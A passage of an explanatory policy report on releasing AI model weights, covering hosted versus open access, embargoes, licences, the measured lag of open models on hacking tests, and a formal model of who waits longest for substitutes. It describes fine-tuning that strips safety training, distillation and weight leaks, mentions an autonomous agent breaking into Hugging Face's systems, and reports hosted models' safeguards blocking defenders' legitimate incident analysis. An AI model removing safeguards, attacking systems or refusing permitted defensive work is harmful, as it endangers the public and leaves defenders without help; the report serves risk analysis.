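# Between Open and Closed: Delays, Licences, Withheld Agent Software and Bloc Access for AI Model Weights

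## Weights, hosted access and the range between open and closed release

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A developer can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them on its own computers and sell access through an app, website or programming interface (API). Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of major models. Anthropic keeps its weights private, and OpenAI does the same with its strongest models.

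There are other options between open and closed release. A developer can delay publishing the weights, or publish them without the software that turns a model into an agent. A government can require a licence before the most powerful models are released, and a group of allied states can get better terms than everyone else. All four options are based on the fact that whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it.

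### What weights are

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by large stored tables of numbers, called weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training compares the model's predictions with real text an enormous number of times, each time adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The model's abilities in subjects such as French grammar or chemistry are spread across the weights, and nobody can identify them just by reading the numbers.

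The program that runs the calculation is short by comparison and often public. The weights are the expensive part. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of that spending without repeating it. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source".

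### What a provider controls, and what it loses

Hosted access means using a model that runs in the provider's data centre, either by typing questions or by having a program send them through the API. Customers can build products with it, and some providers let them fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples, though the provider keeps the altered weights. Customers cannot copy the weights, inspect the calculations inside the model, run it offline or remove the filters around it. They also cannot hold on to a version that works well for them, because the model behind an interface can change without notice (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*).

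Because every request passes through its machines, the provider has five levers:

- monitoring, to spot patterns of abuse;
- rate limits, which cap how much any one customer can do;
- bans on particular accounts;
- updates to the model or its filters, which reach all users at once;
- withdrawal of the whole model.

None of these controls works fully on a downloaded copy. The copy runs on someone else's hardware and need not report back to the developer, who cannot see what it does, slow it down or switch it off. A ban still shuts a person out of the developer's own service, but that matters little to someone with the file on their own machine. The developer can publish corrected weights, but each holder decides whether to install them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller loss in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A host can watermark whatever the model produces,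 but a person running the weights themselves can leave the watermark out.

When a developer releases a model's weights, some of its control over users passes to the cloud companies that host the model. These companies can monitor and ban their paying customers much as the developer could. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to a less strict host, or rent machines and run the model alone. Hosted access gives more control than open release, which leaves almost none, but that control is imperfect. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models.

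### Six levels of access

The idea of release as a range goes back to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which sorted the generative systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels:

1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind's Gopher is an example.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and uses the intervals to study its risks, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.
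3. **Hosted.** Users work through a ready-made interface and can do little more than enter a prompt and look at the result, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. **Cloud or API.** Users' own programs can query the model and sometimes fine-tune it, while the provider tracks activity. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way.
5. **Downloadable.** Users get the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
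6. **Fully open.** Weights, data, code and documentation are all public, as with the language model BLOOM.

An app and an API differ in convenience, but the provider keeps the weights in both cases, so "hosted access" can cover both. Staged release fits the list less well because it is a timetable that could include any of the other five levels, which describe what a user can reach. The later scale by Bengio and colleagues has seven levels and does not include staging, which they treat separately as a way to reduce risk.

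In Solaiman's framework, a developer also chooses whether to open a level to the public or gate it, admitting only approved users. Gating works fairly well on an API because the provider can revoke access, but it is weak for downloads because an approved researcher can pass the file to someone who was never approved. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, and it probably is one for casual users.

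### Available and usable

Two years later Solaiman and colleagues argued that the debate had focused on who may have a model and neglected who can use it. They divided access into resourcing (the hardware and the money), technical usability (the skills a person needs, and the interfaces that reduce that need) and utility (which thin documentation can reduce, for instance, by limiting what a researcher can learn from a model). They estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of 2024, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. The longest inputs required twelve chips.

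Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is far larger. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. The model uses only 104 billion of them to compute any one token, because much of it consists of 896 "expert" sub-networks, of which it uses 16 at a time. This reduces calculation but not memory use, since all the experts have to be kept available in case the next token needs different ones.

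Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to serve the model efficiently, but it can run on fewer. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for running models, K3 barely fits on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 if they are B200s. So very few people can run Kimi K3, although anyone with enough disk space can own a copy. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* predicts that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer it at scale.

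Hardware is a poor safeguard, though, because it is more likely to exclude hobbyists and small hospitals than state agencies. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. People without the chips can still use these models through a cloud host. Developers also make smaller models that imitate large ones. Solaiman and colleagues mention a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights that runs on a personal computer.

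### What open weights are good for, and what they put at risk

The benefits of open release come from the same loss of central control. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own premises, without sending patient records or client files to a third party, and can keep the same version for years. Researchers can check a developer's claims independently and examine the model's internals, as much work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) requires. Small companies can build on a model they could never have afforded to train, which puts some pressure on the few firms that could. Speakers of languages that large providers neglect can adapt the model for themselves. Closed release, by contrast, exposes users' prompts to the provider and excludes people through price or eligibility rules, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

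The first main risk is that users can remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. A few harmful examples can be enough, according to Tse and colleagues, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. Even methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but one person can do it and publish the modified model for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A stronger defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times better than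 defences added after training, but it does not protect against a user who gives the model the missing information in a document.

The other main risk is that nobody can recall released weights. A developer who mistakenly delays release loses some months of benefit but can still publish the weights later, whereas a mistaken release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems* compares two cases. In the first, outside evaluators found after release that a hosted model flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the provider could still reverse the release. In the second, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have reversed the release. Hugging Face can delete a model from its pages, which stops many casual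 users, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies.

### Marginal risk

How much these dangers count against a particular release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. A new open model that helps with phishing emails no better than a dozen models already in circulation adds almost no phishing risk, even if people use it to write many such emails. The first open model that can find serious flaws in widely used software may add a large risk even though closed models can do the same work, because providers of closed models can watch for abuse and ban accounts. Marginal risk therefore depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at less than a year.

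Marginal risk has a known weakness as a measure, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise some risk by 3 per cent over its previous level, no single one looks alarming, but together they raise it by about a third (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, and also that the effect of a single release is hard to estimate in practice. Marginal risk is still the better measure for judging a single decision, but a regulator who uses nothing else will miss the trend.

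### Four restrictions between open and closed

Each of the four intermediate restrictions holds back a different thing.

| Restriction | Held back | From whom | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | The weights, while hosted access is open | Everyone outside the developer | Until a set date or condition | The developer, or a law |
| Release licence | Weights of models above a threshold | The public, or recipients abroad | Until the authority agrees, which may be never | A government |
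| Weights without scaffolding | The developer's agent software | Everyone who downloads the weights | As long as the developer likes | The developer |
| Bloc access | The weights, or the better terms of access | Users outside a favoured group of states | As long as the political arrangement lasts | Governments, or a developer following their policy |

The interface period is the time when a model is available only by hosted access, before its weights are released. An embargo is the rule or promise that sets the length of that period. A threshold is a level of some measure, such as computing power or capability, above which a restriction applies. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can carry out a long task instead of answering one question. Developers often call it a harness or an agent framework. Moonshot AI recommends its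 own scaffolding, Kimi Code, for use with Kimi K3.

Solaiman's levels all describe decisions that a developer makes about its own model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts them with its own proposal, in which regulators would run the tiers. A developer that chooses an embargo can shorten it a week later if a competitor releases first, and its choice does not bind anyone else. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A legal duty removes that freedom for every developer in the state's jurisdiction, but it does not bind developers elsewhere and cannot recall weights that have already been released.

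The word "licence" has two meanings here. A release licence is official permission to publish weights or send them abroad. The licence that comes with a downloaded model is a private contract that sets the developer's terms for users. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, Kimi K3's contract requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. A large cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply. Such terms do little to stop someone who means harm. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly forbade it.

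## How long a restriction holds and whom it delays

A restriction on a model holds until the people it targets can get a comparable ability from a substitute, which may be a rival's model, a stolen copy of the weights, or a weaker model that has learned from the restricted one. The substitute only has to be good enough for the task at hand. Commey notes that a model can replace a restricted one for finding vulnerabilities (exploitable software flaws) without replacing it for breaking into a network unaided. The same restriction can therefore hold for a long time against one kind of attack but only briefly against another.

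### Routes to a substitute

The most common way around a restriction is for someone else to build a similar model. In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to reach the same class within six to twelve months. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. Criminals would still find a rival's hosted model a poor substitute, because the rival can also monitor and ban its users. It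 loses that control if it publishes the weights.

That is often a foreign release. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with six smaller versions, under a licence that allows almost any use. American laboratories had no control over the release. Commey observes that US controls on chip exports may slow the training of the next such model but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained.

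Foreign releases help defenders too. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's response team tried to use hosted commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. After this delay, the team did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One incident is not enough to establish how often this happens.

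Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread through file-sharing networks. A leak like this ends the restriction for everyone at once, while a theft by a spy agency ends it only for that agency, and the developer may not find out.

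Distillation lets a developer train a model to imitate a stronger one without having the stronger model's weights. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model displays its reasoning, the new model can learn the intermediate steps as well. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

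Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that it explains theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cited an unnamed US official who called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Providers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning and watching for suspicious accounts, but they can't rule it out while they sell access. Even if a developer delays publishing a model's weights, the model can therefore be distilled from the first day of the interface period.

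The last route is to buy access through an intermediary. A reseller opens accounts in a permitted country and passes on requests from customers the provider would refuse. The provider can close those accounts if it notices. A similar trade exists in chips. Tom's Hardware describes data centres elsewhere in Asia that rented computing power to Chinese companies until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases as a result, so governments can lengthen some of these waits.

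Not everyone can use the same routes around a restriction. A hospital's security team can download a foreign open model, but it can't lawfully use stolen weights and lacks the staff and money to distil its own model. Attackers also differ, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing them by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A poor group that wants to act this month may give up if a restriction adds half a year, while a state programme can wait or steal the weights.

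### The measured gap between open and closed models

Someone who will not steal a restricted model's weights or distil the model has to wait until a good enough open model appears. AISI estimated the length of that wait in July 2026, using two kinds of hacking test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then matched each open model with a closed one that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

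The second test was a cyber range, a simulated company network on which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

Together these results gave AISI its headline figure of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Seven months fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders in hacking. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

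The open models were much cheaper. A full range run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though each DeepSeek run would probably stall earlier. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it did not run the open models on the developers' own services. The figures also exclude the attacker's labour and the work of gaining initial access to the target.

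Other testers get different lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, combines many benchmarks into one scale. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and to Opus 4.6 in hacking. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while AISI found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks. The two bodies tested different skills, and CAISI's benchmarks included abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was weak.

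The research group Epoch AI keeps a running record of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in *Open-weight models*. Its newest figure is for hacking and comes from October 2026, when Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The safety research firm Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

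| Source | When | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking, internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
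| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The trend is hard to read because the rows use different tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI saw the gap between American and Chinese models widening in spring 2026, while an Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly steady. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as chip rental and distillation become harder. AISI's finding that the gap had narrowed applies to mid-2026 and may already be out of date.

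### Why the gap is not an attacker's waiting time

A lag in months does not show how far behind open models are in ability. Epoch AI estimates that its four-month gap equals eight points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model can be a whole jump behind even when the lag is only a few months. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview.

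Kimi K3 shows how large such a jump can be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 overall, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one run out of ten.

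Some attackers, however, don't need to wait for an open model as good as the best closed one. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the corrected code is public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The wait is longer than the gap because someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs the hardware to run it, a way into the target and the skill to use what the model produces. AISI's simulated network has no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems. The figures also cover only hacking. Zhang cites a test of practical biology knowledge on which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model in August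 2025. Restricting the closed model would therefore have protected very little of that kind of knowledge.

### Who waits longer

Commey's model replaces the single gap with a separate wait for each group. A developer keeps an AI model under controlled access from time zero. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute at a rate λS, and ordinary defenders find one at a rate λD. Both rates are constant, so a searcher's chance of success in the next week does not depend on how long they have already searched. At a rate of λ per year, the probability of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

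In Commey's baseline, the adversaries' rate λS is 0.95 a year and the defenders' rate λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. For example, if distillation supplied 0.25 of the adversaries' 0.95, a provider that stopped it completely would lower their rate to 0.70, and they would wait as long as the defenders on average.

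Commey's Proposition 1 compares the total access each group gets under the restriction. Access soon counts for more than access later. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, access a year from now has about 70 per cent of the value of access today. The result follows in three steps:

1. If a group finds a substitute at time T and keeps it, its discounted access from T onwards adds up to e^(−ρT)/ρ.
2. T is random, and the probability density of finding the substitute at exactly T is λe^(−λT). Averaging e^(−ρT) over all possible values of T gives λ/(λ + ρ).
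3. The group's expected access is therefore A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) equals 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ), so it rises with λ. Adversaries therefore have more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. In the baseline, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, out of the 2.86 that either group would have with the model from the start. The difference equals about two months of immediate access. The restriction delays both groups, but it delays defenders more.

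Proposition 2 gives the expected usefulness that publishing the weights at time zero would add for a group by time t. Let q be the model's usefulness to the group. Without release, the group would have found a substitute by then with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release makes access certain, so it adds q·e^(−λt). If the model is equally useful to defenders and adversaries, release adds more for whichever group is slower to find a substitute. In the baseline, with q set to 1 for both groups, release adds 0.50 for defenders and 0.39 for adversaries after one year.

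Commey's baseline makes the model more directly useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release adds more to the adversaries at any date in roughly the first seven months, and more to the defenders after that. Whether release "helps defenders more" therefore depends partly on how far ahead one looks.

The comparison also reverses if defenders are the faster group. Commey's counterexample sets λS at 0.2, λD at 1.5 and usefulness at 1 for both. After a year, release has added e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 for the adversaries and e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 for the defenders, so the adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much. This could happen if most defenders were large companies that could quickly buy a comparable service and the adversaries were an isolated group with few contacts.

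A third group, the opportunists, would misuse a model if it were easy to get but will not look for a substitute. Their rate of finding one is close to zero, so releasing the model adds nearly its full usefulness to what they can already do. This is the best argument for restriction in Commey's framework, and it holds even if every spy agency already has a copy.

### When open release beats control

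Proposition 3 combines these effects in a simplified case where each unit of capability always does the same amount of harm or good. Under open release, sophisticated adversaries have the model from the start, so the rate at which they find substitutes doesn't affect the outcome. Under control, a higher rate means they do more harm and control achieves less.

H is the total discounted harm these adversaries would do if they had the model from day one. N is the net loss from open release, compared with control, if they could never find a substitute. It equals all the harm that release would let them do, plus opportunistic misuse and the loss from being unable to recall the weights, minus the benefits of openness. The ratio θ = N/H is the share of H that must be unavoidable before release becomes the better choice. Under control, the unavoidable share is λS/(λS + ρ). Setting this share equal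 to θ gives a threshold rate of λS = ρθ/(1 − θ). Control is better below that rate and release is better above it.

If ρ is 0.35 and θ is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is the better choice if adversaries need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15 a year, and release is better only if they need less than four months on average.

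The threshold exists only when θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse and the permanence of release do enough harm that control is never worse than release, even when sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at once. If θ is 0 or less, openness brings enough benefit that release is at least as good as control, however long those adversaries take to find a substitute. The argument that "the Chinese already have it" therefore settles the question only if its proponent also shows that θ is below 1.

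Commey presents the numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. The assumption that the two groups search independently is also doubtful. When DeepSeek or Moonshot AI publishes a model, both groups' waits can end on the same day. If an adequate open model always arrived four to seven months after a closed one, that route alone would give each group a rate of about 1.7 to 3 a year, well above both of Commey's baseline values. The difference between λS and λD would then come from the routes that one group can use and the other cannot, mainly theft, distillation and illicit resale, and these are the hardest to observe. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

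- how long sophisticated actors need to find an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders of different kinds need, and what it costs them, to find one they can lawfully use;
- how long it takes to get from access to a model to tested protection in use;
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra defence wider participation produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attack or into protection;
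- how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own machines.

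## Publishing weights after an interface period

Publishing the weights after an interface period is the mildest of the four restrictions. Anyone can eventually have the model, so the value of the delay depends on what people do during it.

### How an embargo works

The developer first launches the model as a hosted service, either for everyone or for a small group. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a gradual version. The American company, which published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, would first give selected defenders API access to a model, then open monitored access to the public. It could also let customers fine-tune a hosted copy, as they do on its Tinker service, and let vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals.

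During the interface period, the developer watches how people use the model. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. But monitoring probably undercounts the misuse that publication would bring, because a careful attacker who knows the weights will be published can wait for them.

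The developer can then improve its filters and train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, while other companies patch flaws the model helped them find in their software. Only the patches keep their full value after the weights are published, so they are the best reason for an interface period.

Before deciding whether to publish, the developer has to test the model without its safeguards, as an attacker would have it. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their hacking ability and their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned versions did about as well as open models already available. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling and found nothing that would add meaningfully to existing risks. Inkling had no interface period, so all of this testing happened before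 launch.

If the results are bad, the developer can extend the embargo or keep the model hosted permanently. Thinking Machines does not promise that its stages will end in publication, and it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss about a week before the planned launch to do more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning the company could not withdraw the model later. OpenAI published the model in August.

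One objection to this sequence is that a rival could distil the hosted model and publish a close imitation, without the original's safeguards, before the embargo ends. Keeping the model hosted permanently would not solve this, because rivals would have even longer to distil it. The developer can reduce the risk by admitting only vetted defenders at first, but it then learns less about how ordinary users and criminals behave.

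### When the embargo ends

The simplest rule for ending an embargo is a fixed date. Moonshot AI promised Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026, so customers could plan around the date and anyone could check whether the company kept its word. The weakness of a fixed date is that the weights are due even if no one has patched their software by then.

A milestone ties publication to a result. Commey recommends milestones such as tested patches, protection for particular systems, and coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported a simpler milestone. Thinking Machines would publish Inkling-Small's weights after testing, and it has since published them. Milestones suit the purpose of an embargo best, but the developer usually both sets them and judges whether it has met them. They can also be impossible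 to meet in full. Some organisations never install patches, so a developer that waited for every organisation to install them would never publish.

A developer can also wait to publish a model's weights until it has a successor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tended to publish an old model once a newer one is stable, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). The developer loses little revenue this way, since customers are already leaving the old model. But the length of the embargo then depends on the company's product schedule, not on how dangerous the old model is. If the successor takes two months, defenders have only that long to prepare.

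Finally, a developer can publish once an equally capable open model exists elsewhere, on the grounds that its own weights then add little risk. Thinking Machines used this argument for Inkling. It accepted that matching existing models on tests of dangerous capabilities was not enough, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Even with these checks, two developers can keep justifying new releases by citing each other's, while the total risk grows.

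### What developers have done

Few large models have gone through a planned interface period, and developers have often had other reasons than safety for the timing.

| Model | Announcement or hosted launch | Weights | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | Announced February 2019, without hosted access | November 2019 | 264 days |
| GPT-3 | Hosted from 2020 | Not published | None |
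| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026, unpublished in July 2026 | At least 17 months |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Hosted from 20 April 2026 | Not published | None |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted from 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Limited preview 19 July 2026, general access 3 August | Planned for the week of 10 August, since published | Three to four weeks after the preview, if on schedule |

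In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, for purposes such as phishing. It therefore published the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Outsiders could download the weights at each stage, so GPT-2 had an embargo but no interface period. OpenAI later explained that it had published the full model because it had not observed significant misuse. This was weak evidence, since outsiders had downloaded only smaller, less capable versions and OpenAI could not monitor the copies.

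OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through hosted access. It said that API sales would help pay for its research, and that it could adjust access if people found harmful uses. OpenAI did not publish a large language model's weights again until gpt-oss, five years later. It had never promised to publish GPT-3's weights, so it did not have to decide whether to release them.

Moonshot AI kept its promise to publish Kimi K3's weights, which arrived on 27 July (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), eleven days after the launch. In its launch post, the company attributed the wait to its work with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to make the model run reliably on their systems. It did not present the delay as a safety measure. Until the weights arrived, developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level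 results* (2026) pointed out. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch. Publishing the weights let other companies serve some of the demand.

Alibaba changed course in 2026. In April it published a smaller Qwen 3.6 model but kept the strongest one, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, available only through its API, as crypto.news' *Alibaba introduces Qwen 3.6-Max-Preview as its most advanced AI model yet* reported. Many developers complained. Others pointed out that Alibaba had never published a Max model, as Doolpa's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) notes. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the next version was also closed.

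Three days after Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights. Only customers of certain Alibaba services could use the preview, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). On 3 August, Alibaba opened the API to developers worldwide and said it would publish the weights a week later (Quartz, 2026). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls the release of the weights a strategic shift for the company. The timing suggests that competition from Kimi K3 played a part, though Alibaba may have planned the release earlier.

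xAI has a mixed record. It published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024 under a licence that allows almost any use, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before. The licence was stricter this time and forbade people to use the model to train other large models, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. Musk also said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*.

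The six months ran out in February 2026. That month someone asked Musk on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and Musk answered "Yes". He was only repeating the pledge, but TechBriefly treated his answer as fulfilling it. xAI had still not released the weights by late July, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, which summarises a Reddit discussion. The source is weak, but if it is right, xAI was then about five months late.

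A developer that breaks a promise of this kind loses some goodwill and little else. It also has a reason to break it, because hosted access brings in subscriptions, usage data and customers who find it hard to leave. Commey points out that these benefits continue whether or not the delay protects anyone, so a company may prefer a longer restriction than would be best for society. Users who need the weights therefore have little reason to trust a vague pledge. A promise with an exact date a few days away, like Moonshot AI's, is easier to trust.

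### The defender-first window

Whether eleven days is too short to be safe depends on how fast defenders work. Commey calculates this in Proposition 5 for a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model at time zero and everyone else waits until the developer publishes the weights at time τ. Anthropic gave defenders a similar early start with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, though it did not plan to publish that model's weights.

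Having the model protects nobody until the defenders have used it to find flaws, written patches and installed them. They gain a head start only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate of μ a year, so they take 1/μ years on average, and that attackers independently find a substitute at the rate λS. The probability follows in three steps:

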